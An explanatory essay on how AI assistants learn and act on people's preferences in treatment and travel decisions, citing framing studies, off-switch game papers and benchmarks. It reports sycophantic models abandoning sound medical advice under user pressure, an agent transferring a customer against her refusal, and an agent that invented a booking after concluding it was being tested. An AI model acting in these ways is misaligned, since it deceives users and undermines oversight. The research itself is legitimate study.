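One possible reason is that people's answers stay close to the value the questions start from. *Time trade-off*, a review of that method's variants, cites a study by Samuelsen and colleagues in which the starting point influenced the answers. It also notes that with titration the number of questions depends on the answers, so people may work out how to finish sooner.

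An error of this size could cancel the benefit of asking. Clara should have knee surgery unless living with the pain has a utility above 0.9, and the assistant starts out treating all values from 0.6 to 1 as equally likely. If ping-pong gives the right number and titration adds 0.12, an assistant that uses titration will advise against surgery for every patient whose true utility is above 0.78. That advice is wrong for the 30% of patients between 0.78 and 0.9, and the average utility across all patients is 0.8945. Recommending surgery to everyone without asking would give an average of 0.9.

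If titration is accurate and ping-pong gives figures that are 0.12 too low, an assistant that uses ping-pong will never get a figure above 0.88. It will therefore recommend surgery whatever the person answers.

The prenatal program may avoid part of the problem because it doesn't search for an exact number. But the risk in one question could still influence the answer to the next, and a program that bases each question on the last answer will give different people different sequences of questions.

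### Survival, mortality and separate decisions

How the options are described can matter even more than the order of the questions. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some of them read how many patients survive.

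| Of 100 patients, number alive | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

People's choices between medical treatments can depend on how the outcomes are described. In a study reported in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986), people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients survive each treatment, and others read how many die. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during or soon after the operation, 32 within a year and 66 within five years. For radiation, the figures are 0, 23 and 78. Both groups received the same facts, but only 18% of those who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors than among patients. Tversky and Kahneman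 suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero looks like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chance of being alive at each date. Those effects are easier to defend than the effect of replacing "90 live" with "10 die", which adds no information. A patient who sees the word "surgery" can expect scars and a stay in hospital, and a life expectancy summarises the figures differently.

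If the mortality wording moves people only from surgery to radiation, 18 in 100 would choose radiation under either wording, 56 would choose surgery under either, and 26 would switch. Most people would therefore make the same choice under both wordings, but an assistant that has used only one wording can't identify who would switch.

Tversky and Kahneman observe that the inconsistency would disappear if people translated every description into the same terms, such as survival rates. An assistant could do this for them. But it would get equally consistent answers by always describing deaths, and 26 more patients in every 100 would then choose radiation than if it always described survival. Whoever picks the wording therefore has some control over the decision, and a chatbot picks the wording of every message it sends. Wording can also affect answers to the questions about utilities. *Overcoming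 inherent problems of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits*, a study of kidney patients, notes that an interviewer can present the alternative in a standard gamble or time trade-off as either a gain or a loss.

People can also give reasonable answers to separate questions that add up to a bad plan. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of winning $1,000;
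- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

People chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and also between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most preferred the sure gain (84%) and the risky loss (87%), and 73% chose both. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When people saw the combined results, they always chose the better pair.

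An assistant that asks a traveller about the flight, the hotel and the cancellation insurance one at a time could plan a similarly poor trip from her honest answers.

### Whose rating of an illness should count

Many medical questions are about conditions the person has never experienced. Healthy people often rate an illness or disability as worse than the people living with it do. One explanation is that patients adapt by finding new ways to do things and new things to enjoy, while a healthy person imagining the illness probably pictures the first weeks rather than later years. Healthy people may also focus on what the illness would take away and forget how much of an ordinary day would stay the same.

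Some of the gap between sick and healthy people's ratings may come from how they use the scale. Someone who has been very ill may call a day "good" when a healthy person would call it mediocre, even if the day would feel the same to both.

Health services have to decide whose ratings to use when they compare treatments. *Societal preference values for advanced melanoma health states* took its utilities from members of the public in Britain and Australia, following a recommendation by NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Supporters argue that the public pays for the treatments and that anyone might need them. An obvious objection is that members of the public are guessing what these health states are like.

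Using patients' ratings, though, makes a cure look less worth funding when patients have adapted well to their illness. If the public rates life with an illness at 0.6 and patients rate it at 0.8, a cure is worth 0.4 by the public's rating but only 0.2 by the patients'. For a treatment that prolongs life without curing the illness, patients' ratings have the opposite effect, because each extra year counts for 0.8 instead of 0.6.

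The same gap can change an assistant's advice to one person, even though the assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute. Suppose Karin can have a safe operation that leaves her with a permanent disability, or a riskier one that kills 12% of patients but would otherwise leave her healthy. The riskier one has an expected utility of 0.88. If healthy people rate life with the disability at 0.80 and people who have it rate it at 0.92, Karin should choose the riskier operation if the assistant uses the healthy people's rating, and the safe one if it uses the rating from people with the disability.

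Karin's own rating should decide, but she is healthy now, so it is partly a forecast of how she would feel with the disability. The assistant should tell her that people with the disability rate it higher than most people expect, explain what their days are like, and then ask her again. This may change her answer, but unlike rewording "90 live" as "10 die", it gives her information about the outcome. If she still rates the disability at 0.80, the assistant should accept that, because she would have to live through the period of adapting and may not want to become someone who has got used to it.

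### Models that give way to the user

Even a sound assessment can go wrong if the assistant is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with what the user says or seems to want at the expense of accuracy. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in conversations where users asked for advice about the care of their ageing parent, child or animal.

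A language model wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and professional reference material. Each case has an appropriate action and an inferior one. Another model played the caregiver for up to five rounds, while the model under test acted as the doctor or vet. The caregiver either asked neutrally or asked for the inferior action. In some versions the caregiver also had one of five personas, such as someone who feels frightened and guilty, or someone who claims to know the patient best. The medical facts stayed the same throughout.

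The table shows how often the model had given inappropriate advice by the fifth round, among cases in which it gave appropriate advice when first asked neutrally.

| | Neutral | Persona only | Asks for inferior action | Persona and inferior action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% |
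| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% | 83.3% |

When caregivers asked for the inferior action, the failure rate rose by 10 to 51 percentage points. A persona without such a request raised it by only 2 to 7 points, so the models responded much more to what caregivers wanted than to how they talked. Most failures came after the caregiver asked again, so a test with a single message would have missed them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of its first replies to such requests, but the total reached 42% after one follow-up.

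The most effective persona was the caregiver who said that only the inferior option was manageable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 65% of the time with that persona. In one conversation, a parent wanted acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who often spat up milk. Claude Sonnet 5 explained that the drug wouldn't help and carried risks. When the parent said again that medicine was the only realistic option, the model repeated its objections but offered to write the prescription.

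These rates may be too high, because another language model judged the advice. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about children and older adults. Where matching conversations could be compared, asking for the inferior action raised the failure rate by 20 points in one trainee's ratings and 17 in the other's, compared with 47 in the model's. All three sets of ratings show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

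In a further test with 112 of the eldercare cases, the user was sometimes the patient and sometimes the patient's adult child. The request raised the failure rate of the same six models by 35 points when it came from the patient and by 33 when it came from the child. When the child asked for the inferior action, the models asked about the parent's own wishes, or suggested checking them, in only about one in seven of the replies the researchers examined. An assistant that learns the child's preferences in this way may fit its advice to those preferences instead of the parent's.

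Models don't always give way. In the same test, the failure rate of a seventh model, Muse Spark 1.3, rose by only 3 points when the patient asked for the inferior action and by 6 points when the child did.

### Learning from the user without flattering them

In a preference-sensitive decision, an assistant should change its advice when it learns what the person wants. If Ben says that he copes well with his back pain, the assistant should raise its estimate of how good his present life is, but not change its estimate that surgery brings lasting relief to 75% of patients like him. An evaluator could test for sycophancy by asking a model for that percentage before and after Ben states his preference.

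In a related comparison, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (*BASIL*, 2025) give a model an opinion and attribute it either to the user or to somebody else. If the model's estimate moves further when the opinion is the user's, they count the difference as sycophancy. They found such differences when models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

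The method would suit Jonas's opinion about the death rate of his operation, because that opinion is no better evidence than a stranger's. But his opinion about living with his illness should count for more than a stranger's, so the method wouldn't suit it.

An assistant learns very little when a person repeats a remark, because anyone who has said something once might say it again. When the patient mentioned that she had given up her garden, the probability that she resembles Ana rose from 50% to 80%. If she said it again, an assistant that treated the second remark as new evidence would wrongly raise the probability to 94%. The caregivers in Mishra and colleagues' study likewise kept asking without adding any medical facts. Their persistence may show that they feel strongly, but it isn't evidence about whether the drug works.

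Sycophancy is particularly harmful when someone is still forming a preference. A patient who says "I suppose I'd rather have the operation" may be trying out the idea. If the assistant agrees at once and lists the advantages, she may take its agreement as independent support for a view that came only from her.

### What people leave out

Users can also mislead an assistant by not telling it enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally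 would, mostly internet searches.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%. These people chose the right kind of care about as often as the control group but were worse at naming conditions.

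The study tested judgments about symptoms and care, which have right answers, not what the participants valued. It is still good evidence that people don't pass on everything an assistant needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, even though the participants had the whole scenario in front of them. The user added further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

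A real patient has no written list of her values, so she may leave out even more. She is especially likely to omit facts that don't seem medical, such as Clara's responsibility for her father.

Participants also failed to use some of the information the models gave them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Some participants ignored correct suggestions, which limits how far one can assume that users simply adopt what a chatbot tells them.

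The researchers collected the data in 2024, and current models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. The simulated users did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. UserBench, PrefDisco and TravelBench rely on simulated users, so their scores may be a poor guide to how well an assistant would draw out a real person's preferences.

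### Ways to check an answer

An assistant can check an answer by asking about the same preference in two ways. Repeating one method isn't enough, since the volunteers in Lenert and colleagues' study gave similarly skewed answers weeks later. If the two methods differ by 0.12, as in Clara's example, they lead to different advice only for the 30% of patients whose utility is between 0.78 and 0.90 on the lower measure. For everyone else, the advice is the same and the assistant can act on it. When the advice conflicts, the assistant should describe life with the pain and life after the operation in more detail and let the patient choose between them, rather than just average the two numbers.

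An assistant can also give both sides of every figure: "Of 100 people who have this surgery, 90 survive the operation and 10 die." This should help if Tversky and Kahneman are right that people don't convert one description into the other by themselves. But their figures don't show whether people who saw both would choose radiation 18% of the time, 44% or somewhere in between. The evidence for showing a complete plan is stronger, since nobody chose the worse pair of bets after seeing the combined results. So before booking a trip, an assistant should show the traveller the total price and the chance of each arrival time, even if she has already approved every part.

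An assistant can tell the person what preference it has inferred, so that they have a chance to correct it. A summary such as "You value reliability" is too vague to disagree with. A better summary states the trade-off and what would follow if the assumption were wrong, which gives a traveller less reason to agree out of politeness. For example, the assistant could say, "I've assumed you would rather wait two more hours than take a one-in-nine chance of missing your connection. If not, the earlier flight is better for you." When the user is a caregiver, the assistant should also ask whether the preference is the patient's own or what the caregiver wants for them.

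Finally, the assistant should ask before it reveals a recommendation. If the first number in a time trade-off can pull people's answers towards it, a confident recommendation could plausibly do the same. The drawback is that asking first exposes the model to the user's wishes before it has assessed the facts. In Mishra and colleagues' study, five of the six models in the table gave appropriate advice in 88% to 96% of cases when the caregiver had not yet expressed a preference.

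The assistant could get both benefits by estimating the probabilities first, without revealing them, then asking what the person values, and then combining the two into a recommendation. If it later changed its estimates, it would have to name the new medical fact that justified the change. This procedure would probably protect patients better than telling the model to put patients first. Mishra and colleagues added such an instruction in the cases about children. When a caregiver with a persona asked for the inferior action, the failure rate fell from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and only from 81% to 77% for Qwen 3 8B.

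## The cost of acting on an incomplete model of the person

A traveller can answer every question accurately and still leave out something that matters to her. Without that information, the assistant has to decide whether to suggest a flight, reserve it or pay for it. The right choice depends on how much the wrong flight could harm her and whether she could undo the booking.

### How a better search can lead to a worse trip

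Suppose Leila (fictitious, like the other travellers here) has a chronic illness and needs to lie down for a few hours between long flights. She asks for a cheap, quick journey and doesn't mention the illness. The assistant counts each hour of travel as a $10 cost and finds three itineraries.

| Itinerary | Price | Journey | Rest between flights | Cost in price and time | Cost to her health | Full cost to Leila |
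|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight stop | $620 | 26 hours | 9 hours | $880 | $0 | $880 |
| Afternoon stop | $540 | 19 hours | 4 hours | $730 | $60 | $790 |
| Quick connection | $480 | 15 hours | 1 hour | $630 | $500 | $1,130 |

An assistant that found only the two longer itineraries would book the one with the afternoon stop, which is the best of the three for her. If it searched more widely and found the quick connection, it would book that instead and leave her $340 worse off. Rest takes time, so an assistant that keeps shortening the journey will eventually cut the rest she needs.

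Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem mathematically. In their model, a person cares about several attributes but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them, and the machine improves those as far as it can. However low a level of utility one names, the person eventually falls below it if these conditions hold:

- The attributes share a limited resource, such as time or money, so beyond some point improving one means worsening another.
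- Changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns help to ensure this, since the tenth hour saved is worth less than the first.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains on the listed ones.
- The goal never changes, and the machine pursues it to the end.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The total value rose at first and later fell below its starting point, whichever two of these the website optimised.

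Leila's trip fits the model only in part. Airlines sell a limited number of flights, so her loss can't exceed that of taking the worst itinerary on sale. Some omitted attributes also don't compete with the listed ones. A nonstop flight, for example, might have saved her both time and effort. The danger is greatest for things that use up time or money, such as rest, long connections, luggage and flexible tickets. An assistant told to save time and money should ask about these before cutting them.

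One remedy is to leave the unlisted attributes as they are. If Leila's last trip suited her, the assistant could look for a cheaper ticket with an equally long stop. Any saving is then a gain, because nothing else has changed. But the assistant has to know which attributes to preserve, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when a person cares about many things and some of them are unknown.

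Another remedy is to let the person revise the goal during the search. The assistant could show Leila the afternoon stop before looking further and point out that it cuts her rest from nine hours to four. That would give her a reason to mention the illness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revisions can produce steady improvement. The machine must take small steps between revisions, work on the attributes the person cares about most at that moment, and give up an unlisted attribute only when it gains something on a listed one. Without that last condition, the machine could do great harm for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

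### When to act and when to ask

An assistant can safely take larger steps when the person can easily reverse them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant has misjudged what a traveller wants, and asking her would take time and attention worth $2. If she can change the ticket for $20, booking without asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is less than $2, so the assistant should book. If the ticket costs $600 and she can't get a refund, the expected loss is $30, so it should ask.

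At this error rate, acting and asking are equally good when a mistake costs $40. For the $600 ticket, the assistant would need to be right roughly 99.7% of the time to justify booking without asking. When no option passes the shared-action test, the assistant can use this calculation to decide whether to ask about the remaining uncertainty.

An assistant can also delay the final decision. If the traveller is asleep and the fare may rise, it can book a ticket that she can cancel free of charge the next day, then ask her in the morning. Suppose instead that it can't reach her at all, and a flexible ticket with a $20 change fee costs $25 more than the non-refundable one. The flexible ticket is the better choice because it adds $26 to the expected cost, including $1 for possible changes, while the non-refundable ticket adds $30. Asking her would have been better still, at a cost of $2.

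The 5% may be misleading if it comes from other people's records. Suppose the assistant is wrong about 2% of the time for 95 travellers in 100, and 62% of the time for the other five, who have needs like Leila's. The average is still 5%. But for one of those five, even the ticket with a $20 change fee has an expected loss of $12.40, so the assistant should ask. An and colleagues propose that an assistant might carry out a low-risk action if it has often seen this user's preference in the same situation, but only suggest it if it is relying on patterns from other people. They would also have the assistant tell the user which kind of evidence it used, giving someone with unusual needs a reason to object.

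The sum is also only right if asking prevents the mistake. If a traveller approves 19 out of 20 wrong bookings without reading the details, a $2 question about the $600 ticket prevents only $1.50 of the $30 expected loss. She is more likely to stop reading if the assistant asks her to approve everything separately. If the assistant makes ten small assumptions, each with a 5% chance of a $20 mistake, the expected loss from each is $1, which is too little to justify a $2 question. One short summary of all ten is worth her time if she reads it, because their combined expected loss is $10.

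### Why the sum fails for treatment

Unlike many travel bookings, a nerve injury can't be undone for a fee, and few patients could put a dollar value on the harm. Measuring the loss in utilities avoids the need for a dollar value, but a few people can still have a very bad result when the average loss is small, as happened in the prenatal-testing study.

A patient can still use reversibility to decide what to try first. If Ana tries physiotherapy for three months and it fails, she can probably still have back surgery, but she can't undo surgery. Starting with physiotherapy may mean three months of pain. This reasoning works only if waiting does no lasting harm. A patient with a growing tumour may lose the chance of a cure by postponing treatment.

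Even if an assistant accurately predicts that a patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon still needs her consent if she is able to decide. If she isn't, a surrogate usually has to decide for her and may misjudge her wishes.

The law on consent also covers wishes a patient hasn't stated. In Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered a birth in which the baby's shoulders had become stuck, leaving him with cerebral palsy. His mother had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck. Her obstetrician hadn't mentioned this risk because serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and because she believed that women who knew of the risk would choose a caesarean.

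The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. For example, a small risk of permanent hoarseness may matter little to most patients but a great deal to a singer. The ruling applies to doctors, but an assistant that prepares patients for a decision would do well to follow the same standard. It would have to learn something about the patient before choosing which risks to mention.

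### Letting the person overrule the assistant

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a general reason for a machine to let people overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or show the plan to a person and wait for them to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a ticket for Mateo. It estimates a 90% chance that the ticket would leave him $100 better off and a 10% chance that it would leave him $300 worse off. Booking without asking has an average value of 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300 = $60. If the assistant shows him the ticket first and he refuses it whenever it would make him worse off, the average rises to 0.9 × $100 = $90, so letting him overrule the assistant is worth $30 on average.

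As with a question, the assistant gains because Mateo's decision depends on information that it lacks. This result assumes that his attention costs nothing. If asking him costs $2, the gain falls to $28. When a mistake would cost little, the cost of asking could exceed the gain, as it did with the $20 change fee.

An assistant that is certain the ticket will suit Mateo expects no gain from asking him. If it also believes he sometimes refuses good tickets by mistake, it will expect to do harm by letting him choose. This is true even if its certainty is unjustified, so an overconfident assistant has no reason to accept correction when Mateo most needs it to. But an assistant can also be less confident than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes a machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has.

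The case for asking Mateo also weakens if he makes mistakes. If he makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the ticket is good or bad for him, showing it to him is worth $66 on average, still more than the $60 from booking without asking. At 25% the two are equal, and above that the assistant does better by booking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For adults, they assume that mistakes are less likely when more is at stake, which makes asking safer than it is with a fixed error rate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also models a person who decides with an imprecise sense of how good each result would be.

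A patient who can decide for herself has the right to refuse treatment, even if her doctor is sure she is making a mistake. The off-switch argument supports letting her choose only when doing so leads to better results on average, so it can't justify that right.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the second robot has a correct model of her, it can do better by occasionally disobeying. But in simulations, a robot whose model left out attributes she cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant attributes was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

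Leila's trip shows why a missing attribute leads to disobedience. Suppose she rejects the quick connection and tells the assistant to book the overnight stop. That trip is slower and more expensive, so no weighting of price and time can explain her choice. An assistant that assumed its list was complete would conclude that she had made a mistake, when it should infer that she cares about something missing from the list and ask her what it is.

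Milli and colleagues propose a similar check. For a trial period, the robot obeys all the person's orders and records how often its model can explain them. If the model often fails, the robot goes on obeying, since its model probably lacks an attribute. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models lacked attributes, and robots with complete models did as well as before.

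People may also make poor decisions because they lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the program.

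| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission without describing the program, the user does best by agreeing only if she has version 2, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs any version 1 program immediately and asks only about version 2 programs. So the assistant does better by sometimes acting without asking the user, even though she makes no reasoning errors.

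If the assistant could tell the person which program it had, she would approve only the ones that matched her computer, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, letting the person make every decision is as good as any other arrangement. They also find that limited communication can sometimes make it best for the assistant to defer less.

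A traveller faces the same difficulty if an assistant knows about a storm at her connecting airport and asks only, "Shall I book it?" She knows that she has to be at a wedding the next morning but doesn't know that the connection has become risky. The assistant should include the risk in the question.

### Plans that affect other people

A trip often affects people who never speak to the assistant. If Nora plans a holiday for four friends, the assistant may learn a lot about her and nothing about the friend who can't manage stairs. His needs are then omitted attributes, and meeting them would use some of the days and money that could go towards hers.

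Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroupTravelBench*, tested nine language models on 650 trips for groups of two to six people. Each simulated traveller has a hidden list of things they must have, prefer, would rather avoid or reject. They reveal one to three of these at the start and are not supposed to volunteer the rest, so the model has to ask. More than three-quarters of the trips include at least one conflict between travellers. The model can ask someone to compromise or split the group for part of the trip, which lowers its score.

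| | Preferences learned | Fairness | Valid plans | Rating of the planning process, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 54% | 8% | 92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 48% | 1% | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 52% | 7% | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 45% | 12% | 62 |

Fairness is the least satisfied traveller's score as a percentage of the most satisfied traveller's. It matters because a plan can have a good average score even when one person has a bad trip. If one plan scores 9, 8 and 1 for three friends and another scores 6, 5 and 5, the first has the higher average but a fairness of only 11%, compared with 83% for the second.

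A language model acting as judge rated GPT-5.1 highly for how it handled the planning, but GPT-5.1 missed more than two-thirds of the preferences and almost never produced a valid plan. After such a conversation, a group could easily believe that the assistant had understood everyone. Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning, which the other three models used, so its scores may understate its ability.

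The rates of valid plans were low partly because the test was strict. A plan had to pass nine checks on transport, lodging, timing and costs, and the models had only one chance to submit it. The trips were all within China, and the simulated travellers, who waited to be asked, may have been less forthcoming than real friends. But even the best model learned only about two-thirds of what the travellers wanted, which is a poor basis for spending their money.

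An assistant should respond differently to a missing preference than to a disagreement. An and colleagues recommend asking the person whose preference is missing. If people want incompatible things, the assistant could tell them so, suggest a reversible compromise, or follow a rule the group has already agreed on. If it doesn't know who will be affected, it might wait until it does. The assistant may learn that Nora's friends disagree by asking her more questions, but it still won't have their permission to spend their money.

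### Confirmation and cancellation

Developers generally have their assistants ask before spending money. In 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* said the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, says the safeguards included confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product and directs users to ChatGPT Work for longer tasks.

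Byers explains that travellers who book a hotel in Google's AI Mode can review the cancellation policy before they pay. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* reports that Google has given no date for adding flights to this checkout. The hotel or booking platform is the seller and handles customer service, so a traveller who regrets a booking has to contact the seller, even if AI Mode suggested the hotel.

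Requiring confirmation for every purchase is simpler than calculating each time whether to act or ask. It leads to some unnecessary questions about bookings that are easy to change, but it doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate of its own error rate, so an overconfident assistant would still have to ask.

The details an assistant shows the user matter as much as whether it asks for confirmation. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) requires its simulated airline agent to list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before acting. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that "shall I proceed?" may be too brief, and that a confirmation should show the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers affected and any restrictions.

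Even that might not help Leila, who could read a correct itinerary and price without noticing the short layover. A better message would compare the options: "This saves four hours and $60, but you'll have one hour between flights instead of four. You can't change the ticket." Seeing what she would give up may remind her of a need she hadn't stated.

Assistants that only give health advice have a different safeguard, because a doctor still has to prescribe the drug or perform the operation. This protects patients less when an assistant advises them to do nothing, since nobody has to approve a patient's decision to stay at home.

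Cancellation rules determine how much a booking mistake costs. A US rule adopted in 2011 requires airlines to either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, if they book at least a week before departure. The rule applies to tickets bought directly from the airline, so an assistant that books through an online travel agency can't assume the traveller has the same protection. In the European Union, the 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

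A ticket's terms can restrict later changes. In the rules of *τ-Emotion-Bench*, the agent can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket, and it can't add insurance after booking. An assistant that chooses the cheapest fare may therefore remove the traveller's best chance of correcting its mistake, so it should check the terms before deciding whether to ask the traveller.

### Documented mistakes

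The best-known purchasing mistake was made by Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that could use websites. It spent $31 on a dozen eggs for the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, according to AARP, the US organisation for older people. Few shoppers would think to tell an assistant not to pay that much for eggs. The hotel booking in the wrong Naples came from getting a fact wrong, not from missing an unstated wish. In medicine, the closest case is the retired teacher, whose doctors found out in time that the procedure her symptom checker favoured didn't suit her.

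In a simulated conversation from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an airline agent transferred a customer to a human colleague after she had explicitly refused a transfer. An assistant that ignores what a customer tells it can hardly be relied on to respect preferences she hasn't mentioned. The customer later approved a new $186 booking, but a fault in the test prevented the agent from making it.

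In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), another agent couldn't open a booking site, so it invented a reservation and added the flights to the user's calendar. Its written reasoning shows that it had concluded it was being tested, so it might have behaved differently with a real customer. A traveller who trusted such a calendar entry could arrive at the airport without a ticket.

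These cases can't show how often assistants act against people's unstated wishes. People easily notice an absurd price or the wrong city, but Leila would receive a valid ticket for the quick, cheap journey she asked for. If she fell ill on the way, she might never learn that the assistant had found an itinerary with a longer rest, and the company that runs the assistant would probably record the booking as a success.
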